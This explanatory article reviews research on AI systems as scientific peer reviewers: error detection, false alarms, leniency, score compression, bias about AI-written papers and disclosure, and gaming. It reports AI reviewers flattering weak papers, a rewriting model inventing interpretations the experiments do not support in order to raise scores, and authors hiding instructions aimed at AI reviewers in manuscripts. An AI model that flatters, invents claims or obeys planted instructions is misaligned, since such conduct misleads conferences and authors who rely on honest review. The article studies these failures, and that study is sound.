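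Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve AI reviewers. Some were single models given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a prompt of almost 6,000 words. The twelve also included Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run programs and look up papers, and the team's own system, Skepthical, which checks equations with algebra software, recalculates numbers in code and downloads cited papers. The table shows the percentage of errors that each of six reviewers found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it.

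| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
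| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |

The number of errors found varies widely by model. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A detailed prompt helped the weaker models most, raising the share of errors Gemini found to 37% in astrophysics and 51% in machine learning.

Citation errors were the hardest to find in astrophysics, and Skepthical did best on them because it always reads the cited papers. Claude Code could also have looked up those papers, but it never did in the astrophysics runs. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning. The models seem to have learned that literature better, and more of the planted errors there were ones a reader could recognize from general knowledge, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper.

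Skepthical's overall lead in astrophysics also depends on what it is compared with. Zubeldia and colleagues wrote a shorter, 471-word prompt that did little more than name the four kinds of error and give a brief example of each. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, rates statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's. Much of the benefit of a detailed prompt therefore comes from telling the model what to look for. A journal editor, unlike the designers of a benchmark, does not know which kinds of error a submission contains, so the rates in the table are probably higher than the same reviewers would achieve on natural errors.

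The reviewers were also better at finding some trivial errors than some serious ones. In the machine learning papers, they found on average 71% of typos and other cosmetic errors, but only 45% of general issues, which are one level more serious and include invented evidence and methods that contradict the results.

Two small models that other researchers had trained specifically for reviewing did worst. One, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 human reviews of machine learning papers and found fewer than 2% of the errors in either field. Its small size may explain much of this, but learning to write like a human reviewer did not teach it to find errors.

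Alharbi tested two larger but older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 errors in 55 ICLR 2026 papers. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when prompted to check claims against the tables and figures. Without this instruction, neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls where the tables show it rising. When given only the text, the models described figures they had not received in about half of their reviews. These results are weak evidence about the best current models, but they matter to a conference that wants to run a free model on its own computers.

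### From planted errors to real ones

Teo and colleagues tested AI reviewers on both planted and real errors. They inserted 1,164 contradictions into 257 machine learning papers. A language model drew a graph of each paper linking its claims, evidence and methods, and contradictions closer to a main claim were graded as more severe. Their own reviewer reads the paper in three passes before it writes anything. Using Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, it detected more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims. A contradiction counted as detected if at least one of four reviews mentioned it. The reviewer found fewer of the contradictions further from the main claims.

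They then ran it on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error. It raised a problem similar to the authors' stated reason in 26% of cases, and exactly the same problem in 16%. The rates for the AI Scientist's reviewer were 14% and 9%.

Part of this drop may come from the subject matter, since most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics and the reviewer was designed for machine learning. Some authors also gave vague reasons for withdrawing, which makes an exact match difficult. A more basic difference between planted and real errors is that a planted contradiction usually leaves the original claim elsewhere in the paper, so a reviewer can find the error by comparing two passages. A flawed proof may contradict nothing else in the paper, so the reviewer has to follow the argument to see that it fails. Planted errors can also stand out. Human readers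 thought that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions did not fit well with the sentences around them.

Detection rates for planted errors are therefore more useful for comparing AI reviewers than for estimating how many real errors they would catch. A newer model would probably do better on the withdrawn papers, but a high score on planted errors does not show how much better.

### False alarms on clean papers

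A reviewer could find every planted error by objecting to every sentence, so Zubeldia and colleagues also ran each reviewer on the clean copies. They counted a criticism as a false alarm if the judges decided it was clearly wrong. For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of the criticisms were false alarms, and for Skepthical the rate was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable, and across the stronger systems 30% of them were false alarms in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 had good results with the short prompt, but 17% of its criticisms in astrophysics were false alarms, compared with 3% with the detailed prompt.

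The overall rates are much lower than in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, where scientists judged 14% to 18% of AI items to be incorrect. This is partly because Zubeldia and colleagues set a more forgiving standard. A model first discarded criticisms that were tentative or open to interpretation, and criticisms that the judges could not decide on did not count as false alarms.

The figures for mathematics have another problem, because Skepthical's own mathematics module decided which of these criticisms were false. If the module misreads an equation, it can make the same mistake when it judges a criticism of that equation. A false criticism from Skepthical would then not be counted as a false alarm, while a correct one from a rival could be.

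### AI judges grading AI reviewers

Reading thousands of reviews by hand takes a lot of work, so all three planted-error studies used language models to decide what each AI reviewer had found. How much this matters depends on whether the judging model has an answer key.

Automated judges can match human verdicts when the errors are planted, because the judge is told what the error is and only has to decide whether the review mentions it. Zubeldia and colleagues used three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. One of the researchers also checked 132 verdicts on a single paper without seeing the judges' decisions, and agreed with 127 of them. In the other five cases, the judges had credited a reviewer with a detection that the researcher thought it had not made, so the judges may be slightly generous. The judges did not favour reviewers built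 on their own company's models. This test would miss a bias that all three judges share, but there is little room for such a bias when the judge is told what to look for.

If researchers know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can correct for them:

*true detection rate = (measured rate − judge's false credit rate) / (judge's hit rate − judge's false credit rate)*

In Teo and colleagues' checks, their judge, OpenAI's o3, recognized 86.8% of real detections (its hit rate) and wrongly counted about 0.1% of misses as detections (its false credit rate). If those figures hold for the whole benchmark, a measured detection rate of 70% corresponds to a true rate of about 81%, so the judge understated the AI reviewer's detection rate.

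AI judges are much less reliable without an answer key. When Zubeldia and colleagues had AI judges decide whether general criticisms of the clean papers were valid, the verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, and no person checked them. The false alarm rates are therefore less trustworthy than the detection rates.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues use an AI judge for this harder task in PeerReview Bench, a benchmark meant to spare others the 469 hours of expert work. It covers 78 papers, and the judge applies the same three criteria as the scientists did. The results for the three models in the original study are quite different from the scientists' own:

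| AI reviewer | Fully positive, according to scientists | Fully positive, according to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50% | 53% |

The AI judge ranked the reviewers in the same order as the scientists did, but it gave GPT-5.2 a 36-point lead over Gemini, compared with 10 points from the scientists. The two columns do not cover exactly the same papers, and the reviews may come from different runs, but these differences seem too small to explain the 29-point gap between GPT-5.2's two scores.

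Before releasing the benchmark, Kim, Yoon and colleagues checked that AI judges agree with scientists about as often as scientists agree with each other. On correctness, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on 87.9% of items, while two scientists agreed with each other on 85.8%. But a judge that called every item correct would also have agreed with the scientists on roughly 85%, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge can recognize a bad criticism.

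PeerReview Bench also measures recall, the share of the human reviewers' fully positive items that the AI reviewer raises too. The best of the twelve models reached 39%. Recall is partly a test of agreement with the human reviewers, because a true and important criticism that none of them made cannot increase the score.

The correction used for o3 would help here only if the judge made the same mistakes with every reviewer. The judge rated GPT-5.2 far more favourably than the scientists did, but Gemini hardly more favourably, so a single correction for all models would probably be wrong. Scientists would have to rate a sample of each new model's criticisms to find out how reliable the judge's scores are for that model.

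## Leniency and favour towards papers written by AI

An AI reviewer can make accurate criticisms of a paper and still give it the wrong score. Two common complaints are that AI reviewers score everything too high and that they score AI-written papers too high. People often cite evidence for one as evidence for the other, so it helps to define three errors separately:

- **Leniency** is scoring papers higher than their quality warrants.
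- **Score compression** is using so narrow a part of the scale that good and bad papers get nearly the same score.
- **Favour** towards AI-written papers is scoring them higher than human-written papers of the same quality.

The scores in this table are invented. The "deserved" score is what a perfectly fair reviewer would give out of 10.

| Paper | Deserved | Lenient reviewer | Compressing reviewer | Favouring reviewer |
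|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, human-written | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Strong, human-written | 7 | 9 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Weak, AI-written | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Strong, AI-written | 7 | 9 | 5.5 | 8 |

A lenient reviewer that adds two points to every paper still ranks them correctly, so a conference could correct for this by raising its acceptance threshold. A compressing reviewer gets the average right but overrates weak papers and underrates strong ones. A conference could stretch these scores back out, but that would also magnify the random variation in an AI reviewer's scores from one run to the next. A favouring reviewer scores human-written papers fairly but gives AI-written ones an extra point.

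One formula covers all of these reviewers:

*score = 5 + a + b × (deserved score − 5) + c*

Here 5 is the average deserved score, *a* is leniency, *b* is how much of the real difference between papers shows up in the scores, and *c* is a bonus for AI-written papers that is zero for human-written ones. A fair reviewer has *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. The lenient reviewer in the table has *a* = 2, the compressing reviewer has *b* = 0.25, and the favouring reviewer has *c* = 1. A real reviewer can have all three faults at once.

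### Leniency at Agents4Science

The Agents4Science conference had three AI reviewers score the same papers, and their average scores were almost two points apart on a six-point scale. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), who organized the conference, describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Every paper needed an AI system as its main author, but people could be co-authors. The conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete, which left 253. In 23.3% of these, the human co-authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage, from the hypothesis to the writing. The share was 14.9% among accepted papers.

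GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reviewed every paper, using the same prompt and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines. Their average scores were 2.30, 3.0 and 4.23, respectively. The organizers had tuned the prompt beforehand on ICLR papers to make AI scores correlate with human scores. Correlation does not measure leniency, because adding two points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

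Each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went on to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organizers then used both kinds of review to accept 48 papers. On these 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. These averages ignore the direction of the difference, but Gemini's scores must usually have been higher than the expert's, because they were already so high that an expert had little room to score almost three points above them.

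Gemini's lenient scoring also affected which papers the experts saw. If Gemini gave a paper a 6, the other two reviewers' scores only had to average 3 for the paper to pass.

Some of Gemini's reviews were flattering. It called one submission on human-like text generation a "groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the favourable results. The AI reviewers could also be critical, and all three pointed out that another paper contradicted itself about which biomarker best predicted patients' outcomes.

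The gaps between AI and human scores are probably larger on these 79 papers than they would have been on all 253, because choosing papers for their high AI scores tends to pick out the ones that the AI reviewers overrated. No expert scored the other 174, so GPT-5's average of 2.30 shows that it was stricter than Gemini, but not whether it was stricter than a person. The conference had no human-written papers for comparison, so its results can't show whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers.

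### Leniency depends on the model

Baumann and colleagues ran the Agents4Science reviewers on their 60 ICLR 2026 papers, which humans had also scored. The human average was 4.3 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude. Both models were very lenient, but OpenAI's was the more lenient of the two, whereas it had been the harshest at Agents4Science. The model version, the papers and the rating scale were all different, and any of these could explain the reversal.

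The newest models differ from one another just as much. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. One reviewer, TypeSafe AI's Jev, returns a probability for each possible rating and writes no text. The ratings below are for versions of the papers that said their authors had used no AI.

| AI reviewer | Average rating (0–10) | Papers rated "weak accept" or higher |
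|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% |

ICLR accepted 27.4% of papers in 2026, so a conference that followed these recommendations directly would accept far too many papers or too few. Anthropic's models seem to have become much stricter since 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted nearly every paper in Lu and colleagues' test, although the prompts and papers were different.

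Studies of other models also find large differences in leniency. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points higher than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4's scores were closer to the human ones and lower in some research areas. Llama's written comments are also generous. Fichtl and colleagues looked for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of ICLR papers. Such phrases appeared in 47 of 50 Llama reviews and 16 of 50 GPT reviews, though the prompt had not asked for a recommendation, and in 44 of 192 human reviews.

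AI reviews can also be lenient outside conferences. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compares AI and human assessments of articles in a university research evaluation. On several articles that the human experts scored low, the AI reviews described similar limitations in a kinder tone and did not give low scores. One suggested reason is that the models rely on each article's account of why its topic matters, while human experts have their own views about what is important in their field.

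### Score compression and the reviewer's role

Some AI reviewers are lenient mainly because they rarely give low scores. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had GPT-4o review papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. On ICLR's ten-point scale, GPT-4o gave nearly all papers between 6 and 7, whether human reviewers thought they were good or bad, so it overrated the weakest papers most. Raising the acceptance threshold would not help much with such a reviewer, because strong papers would fall below it along with weak ones.

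The same model, GPT-4o, was harsh when it acted as an area chair. Sharma and colleagues gave it the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked for a decision on each. It accepted 44 (19.1%), all of which were among the 107 (46.5%) that ICLR had accepted. Sharma and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may take the labels on the rating scale too literally. An 8 is labelled "accept", but human area chairs know that reviewers usually give an 8 only to a very good paper. An AI reviewer's leniency can therefore depend on its task as well as on the model.

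Reviews that people submit with AI help are less lenient than those that models produce alone. Emi found that ICLR 2026 reviews with more AI-generated text gave higher scores. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports average scores of about 4.4 for fully AI-generated reviews and 4.1 for fully human ones. Emi argues that the higher scores show reviewers letting AI judge the paper for them. But if they had copied the scores of models like the ones Baumann and colleagues tested, the gap would have been two or three points instead of 0.3. Many reviewers probably chose the score themselves, lowered the one the model suggested, or used a stricter model. Reviewers who use AI may also be more generous to begin with.

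Sharma and colleagues found a gap of similar size at ICLR 2024 and 2025, and it mattered most for papers near the borderline. They grouped papers by the score in one human review, which they left out of the analysis. Among papers that scored 5 in that review, when an AI-assisted review disagreed with the final decision, 91.6% of the time it had recommended accepting a paper that ICLR rejected.

### A simulation that finds favour for AI-written papers

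*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written papers did better than human-written ones in a simulated conference. The study took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had an AI author write a new paper from the keywords of each one. An AI reviewer system then scored all 200 papers. Three simulated reviewers scored each paper, read a simulated author reply and scored it again, and a simulated area chair added a seventh score. Papers that averaged at least 6 out of 10 were accepted. A single model, DeepSeek-R1, played every role.

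| | Average score | Won its pair | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written papers | 5.94 | 26% | 49% |
| AI-written papers | 6.21 | 66% | 78% |

The acceptance rates are far apart even though the average scores differ by less than 0.3, because both averages are close to the threshold and the scores vary little. Teo and colleagues also found that AgentReview, the system this reviewer is built on, produces scores with low variance. If a reviewer's scores are close together, a small bonus for AI-written papers can change many decisions.

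Higher scores are evidence of favour only if the AI-written papers were no better. To test this, Li and colleagues had 13 people compare 15 of the pairs without being told which paper was AI-written. Two people judged each pair. They chose the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the AI-written one in 10 (33.3%), with 3 ties. That margin could easily be due to chance, but the judges showed no sign of preferring the AI-written papers, which the AI reviewer had scored about 0.8 points higher in these pairs.

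However, Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, where the AI reviewer was most likely to have overrated the AI-written paper. The check therefore provides little evidence about the other 85 pairs. Six of the judges had never reviewed a paper before, and three were co-authors of the study. The judges also saw the human-written papers without their figures or appendices, which hid signs of who wrote them but may have made them look worse.

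A more serious problem is that nobody ran the experiments in the AI-written papers. Li and colleagues had the AI author predict its results to save time. No paper with invented results deserves acceptance, so in one sense the AI reviewer overrated all of them, but a human reviewer with only the manuscript could not have known the results were invented either. Invented results can also be tidier and more impressive than real ones, so the AI reviewer may have been responding to the results rather than to anything about AI writing.

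Li and colleagues think writing style is part of the reason the AI-written papers scored higher. Those papers were shorter and used a more varied vocabulary, and several features of this style correlated with higher scores across the 200 papers. These correlations add little evidence, because almost any feature that distinguished the higher-scoring AI-written papers from the others would correlate with the score.

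Their polishing test is more informative. A model rephrased human-written papers while keeping the content, and the scores rose as it rephrased more of the text. One average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had rephrased 40% of the text, which is almost as large as the original gap between AI-written and human-written papers. The polished papers seem to have started below the average for human-written papers, so some might have scored higher on a second review even without polishing.

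DeepSeek models had also written the AI papers, so self-preference (a model's tendency to rate its own family's output higher) could explain some of the result, but probably not all of it, because models from other families also favoured the AI-written papers. On three of the topics, GPT-4o gave the AI-written papers an average of 6.17 and the human-written ones 5.99, and a small Gemini model gave them 6.21 and 5.86.

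### How weak papers can create the appearance of favour

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same effect in real reviews, using more than 125,000 pairs of a paper and a review. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a language model had written, and called a text AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. Their main results come from ICLR 2024 and 2025, because ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers too. The average scores were:

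| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews seem to favour AI-assisted papers. They were more generous than other reviews to papers written with and without AI assistance, but the difference was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. After Sharma and colleagues adjusted for research area, it was still 0.376 points larger (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.53).

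But the compressing reviewer in the invented table would produce the same pattern without favouring anyone. Suppose a conference receives ten human-written papers, five weak and five strong, and ten AI-written papers, eight weak and two strong.

1. The human-written papers deserve an average of 5. The reviewer gives half of them 4.5 and half 5.5, so their average is also 5 and they gain nothing.
2. The AI-written papers deserve an average of 3.8. The reviewer gives eight of them 4.5 and two of them 5.5, an average of 4.7, so they gain 0.9 points.
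3. Someone who compares the two gains would conclude that the reviewer favours AI-written papers by 0.9 points. Yet it gives the same score to any two papers of equal quality.

In general, using the formula from earlier:

*apparent favour = c + (1 − b) × (average deserved score of human-written papers − average deserved score of AI-written papers)*

Ordinary leniency, *a*, cancels out because it raises both groups' scores equally. The illusion of favour arises only if the reviewer is more generous to weak papers and AI-written papers are weaker on average.

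At ICLR, 6.2% of papers that a held-out human review scored 3 or lower were AI-assisted, compared with 2.2% of those scored 8 or higher. AI-assisted reviews gave these low-scoring papers 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews did, and the difference disappeared for better papers.

Sharma and colleagues then removed these influences in two steps. They first compared human and AI-assisted reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers that had at least one of each. This rules out the explanation that AI-assisted reviewers were given better papers. AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.340 points higher than human reviews did, and human-written papers 0.244 points higher. The apparent favour towards AI-assisted papers, which is the difference between these two gaps, therefore fell to 0.096 points (p = 0.058).

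Comparing reviews of the same paper does not remove the effect of compression, because weaker papers still gain more. The second step was therefore to repeat the comparison within groups of papers of similar quality.

| Score in the left-out human review | AI-assisted papers in the group | Apparent favour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 66 | +0.08 |
| 6 | 65 | −0.09 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | +0.37 |

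None of these differences is statistically significant. GPT-4o's own reviews of ICLR 2025 papers followed a similar pattern. It seemed to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.625 points, but the effect disappeared (−0.04) when Sharma and colleagues looked only at accepted papers, which vary less in quality. This is to be expected, because GPT-4o gives nearly every paper a 6 or a 7.

These results make a strong bias towards AI-assisted papers unlikely in real reviews, but they can't rule out a small one. Some of the groups contain very few AI-assisted papers, and a single human review is a noisy measure of quality. An analysis that compared different papers within each quality group also found a statistically significant bias of about 0.5 points towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to differences between the papers, because it did not appear when they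 compared reviews of the same paper.

The human reviewers used as the baseline may also be biased. Among the weakest papers, they scored AI-assisted ones about a point lower than the rest. Those papers may have been worse than their left-out review indicated. But if human reviewers dislike prose that sounds like AI, a neutral AI reviewer would seem to favour AI-assisted papers by comparison.

### Reconciling the conflicting results

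In the LLM-REVal simulation, AI-written papers scored higher than human-written ones. Compression can't explain this, because a reviewer that compresses its scores narrows the gap between a weak AI-written paper and a strong human-written one but never puts the weak paper ahead. The higher scores must come from favour, from the impressive invented results, or from some other real or apparent strength of the AI-written papers.

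The two studies also examined different situations. Li and colleagues tested papers written entirely by AI, and a model chose the scores. Sharma and colleagues mostly studied papers that people had written with some AI help, and reviews in which a person could still overrule the model. So there could be strong favour in the first situation and almost none in the second.

In Emi's analysis of ICLR 2026, papers with more AI-generated text got lower scores, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues even more directly. Emi presents this as the opposite of earlier findings that language models prefer their own writing, but his averages combine human and AI reviews, so they could be lower even if AI reviewers favoured AI-written papers. In Sharma and colleagues' data, AI-assisted papers scored lower whether or not the reviewer used AI, but the penalty was smaller when the reviewer did. Plagiarism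 Today reports that AI reviewers in particular scored AI papers about a point lower, but Emi's post does not separate the papers' scores by type of reviewer.

Newer data could settle more of this, because AI-written papers are becoming common. Sharma and colleagues classed only 3.3% of papers as AI-assisted at the latest ICLR they studied. NeurIPS reports that Pangram's detector found AI-generated text in every part of 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) to its 2026 position paper track. Position papers argue for a view and often contain no experiments, so the share may be lower among ordinary research papers.

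### Changing only the disclosure statement

Leysen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers treat a paper differently when it states that AI did the work. They used the section on how the authors used AI, which ICLR requires in every paper from 2027. They replaced the text of this section in their sample of 150 papers and changed nothing else. The new statements ranged from no AI use to AI having done everything. Those in between described help with writing, code or research, or an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. The six reviewers produced 23,652 reviews in total.

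The versions of a paper differ only in this statement, so any consistent change in the rating must come from the disclosure. Studies of real reviews are harder to interpret because the papers they compare also differ in quality. The experiment can't test whether AI reviewers prefer AI-written prose, because the prose stays the same.

Statements about AI help with writing, coding or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. The other two statements lowered them. The table shows the average change in ratings, compared with a statement of no AI use, when the reviewers gave a rating without writing a review first.

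| AI reviewer | AI agent ran the experiments | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Jev | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | −0.42 |

The penalty for a paper done entirely by AI was significant for every reviewer, but the penalty for an AI agent was significant only for Argon, Sonnet and Jev. Asking Flash for a written review first reduced its penalty for a paper done entirely by AI from 4.12 points to 0.51.

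Even a small average penalty can get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rates every paper and the top 27.4% are accepted. They then changed the statement on one accepted paper at a time to say that an AI agent had run the experiments. Reviewing a paper again can also change the decision, so they subtracted that effect. With Sonnet as the reviewer, the new statement led to the rejection of a further 18% of the accepted papers, although it lowered ratings by only 0.19 points on average. The review form has six levels, two points apart, so most papers kept their rating and those that dropped fell by a whole level.

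The experiment used only one wording for each kind of AI use, and the wordings differed in more than the kind of use they described. Only the statement that AI did everything described AI use without also saying that the authors took responsibility for the work, which may explain part of its penalty. The statement about an AI agent was also blunter than most real statements. All the papers came from one conference, none of the reviewers was an OpenAI model, and the language models ran with little reasoning.

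Leysen and colleagues consider the penalty a bias, because the reviewers lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. One could reply that a reviewer with only the manuscript cannot check them, and that AI-run research gives some reason for doubt. At Agents4Science, for example, an automated check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions. But even if the doubt is reasonable, the penalty only affects authors who disclose their use of AI. An author who let an agent do the research and did not say so would avoid it and keep any advantage that AI-written prose brings. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences consider hiding the statement about AI use from AI reviewers while still requiring authors to provide it.

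## Gaming an AI reviewer

Authors game an AI reviewer when they change a paper to raise its score without improving its science. The easiest way is paper laundering, in which a language model rewrites the text without any new experiments. Some authors have instead hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* found that these instructions can still raise scores, far more with some model families than with others. Most conferences forbid hidden instructions, but Baumann and colleagues point out that laundering need not break any rule, because conferences let authors use AI to improve their writing.

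### Gaming and honest improvement

A higher score after a rewrite does not prove gaming, because the paper may have become better. Using the "deserved" score that a perfectly fair reviewer would give, one can write:

*gaming gain = rise in the AI reviewer's score − rise in the deserved score*

A rewrite games an AI reviewer if it raises the AI's score more than it raises human reviewers' scores, so a rewrite that raises both by half a point is not gaming. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, where a rewrite is gaming if it raises the AI reviewer's score a lot but barely changes the consensus of expert human reviewers. Neither definition depends on intent, so an author who asks a model to improve a draft, and believes that it did, can game a reviewer by accident.

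Rewriting a paper's prose can raise its score fairly or unfairly. If the methods section didn't make clear which data the study used and the rewrite does, the paper deserves a higher score, because reviewers rate clarity. It may also deserve a higher soundness score, since reviewers can now check a step that was obscure. But if the original was already easy to follow and the rewrite only sounds more confident, a higher soundness score is unearned.

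Added caveats are harder to judge. Suppose a paper claims that a method works on medical images in general, but the authors tested it only on chest X-rays. Adding a sentence that admits this corrects the overclaim, which is an honest improvement even without new evidence. But an author could also add the sentence to look candid and leave the broad claim in the abstract. Baumann and colleagues' AI reviewer had instructions to reward authors for being upfront about limitations, so it might reward both revisions equally unless it also checks whether the claim changed.

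The clearest case of gaming is an invented interpretation. A model might explain a result by a mechanism that the experiments never tested. The discussion seems deeper, but the paper deserves a lower score than before because the new claim is unsupported. Since the deserved score falls, the gaming gain is larger than the rise in the AI reviewer's score.

### The paper-laundering experiment

Baumann and colleagues tested laundering on the 60 ICLR 2026 papers in their sample. A language model received each paper with its AI review and rewrote the whole text to get a higher score, and the AI reviewer then scored the new version. The researchers tried four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for a total of 24 conditions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was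 statistically significant in nearly every condition. Laundering a paper cost about $0.25.

The gain is similar to one in the LLM-REVal simulation, where Li and colleagues found that first revisions scored higher than the originals, by 0.30 points for AI-written papers and 0.36 points for human-written ones. The 24 conditions show that the effect does not depend on one model or one set of instructions, but they all reuse the same 60 papers, so they provide little evidence about other fields.

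GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter, which suggests that laundering may get easier as models improve. The GPT reviewers also tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues see this as a sign of self-preference, but the GPT reviewers may instead be easier to sway. Both rewriting models came from OpenAI, so adding Claude as a rewriter would help to separate the two explanations.

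To show that the gain came from gaming, Baumann and colleagues counted which words had changed. The laundered papers had more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust". Some edits made larger changes, but these were mostly interpretations that the experiments did not support. This is good evidence that part of the gain was undeserved, but not that all of it was, because an extra "may" sometimes makes a claim more accurate. The rewriting model also had access to the reviewer's complaints, so it could have answered a fair question or cited missing work.

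Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make papers more readable, but they object to laundering because it has no human oversight, adds no experiments and is tailored to the reviewer's preferences. They say that authors who submit a laundered paper are responsible for errors or plagiarism they never noticed. They add that laundered papers grow more alike, which would be a drawback even if each one became clearer.

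This reply gives good reasons to disapprove of laundering, but it does not show how much of the 0.45 is undeserved. A direct test would give human experts the original and rewritten papers, unlabeled, and compare the change in their scores with the change in the AI reviewer's. Baumann and colleagues relied on the word counts instead. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that human judgments would stay the same. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, planned a comparison with human reviewers but dropped it because they could not match the reviews to the right versions of the papers. Without such a test, 0.45 could overestimate the gain from gaming if the rewriting improved the papers, or underestimate it if the invented interpretations made them worse.

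### What a gain of 0.45 points can do

Almost half a point on a ten-point scale sounds minor, but it can matter a great deal to a borderline paper. In this invented example, a conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, and a paper's score varies randomly around its expected value with a standard deviation of one point. If the variation follows a bell curve, then

*chance of acceptance = Φ((expected score − 6) / 1)*

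where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from the mean.

| Expected score | Chance of acceptance | Expected score after laundering | Chance after laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 2% | 4.45 | 6% |
| 5.70 | 38% | 6.15 | 56% |
| 7.00 | 84% | 7.45 | 93% |

Averaging several reviews would not protect the conference, because it reduces the luck in a paper's score but doesn't remove the undeserved 0.45 points. With three independent reviews of each paper, the standard deviation falls to 0.58, and laundering raises the borderline paper's chance of acceptance from 30% to 60%.

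If every author laundered, a conference with a fixed number of places would have to raise its bar for acceptance. At a bar of 6.45, a borderline author who launders would be back to a 38% chance of acceptance, while one who doesn't would have a 23% chance.

### Revisions that leave the evidence alone

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite papers but did not let it change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. It could rephrase the methods and the analysis of results, and it had more freedom in sections such as the abstract and discussion. The system revised each paper for up to eight rounds in response to AI reviews and kept the version that did best. The papers came from a pool of more than 500 recent preprints in machine learning and related fields.

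| AI reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Papers that gained at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58% |

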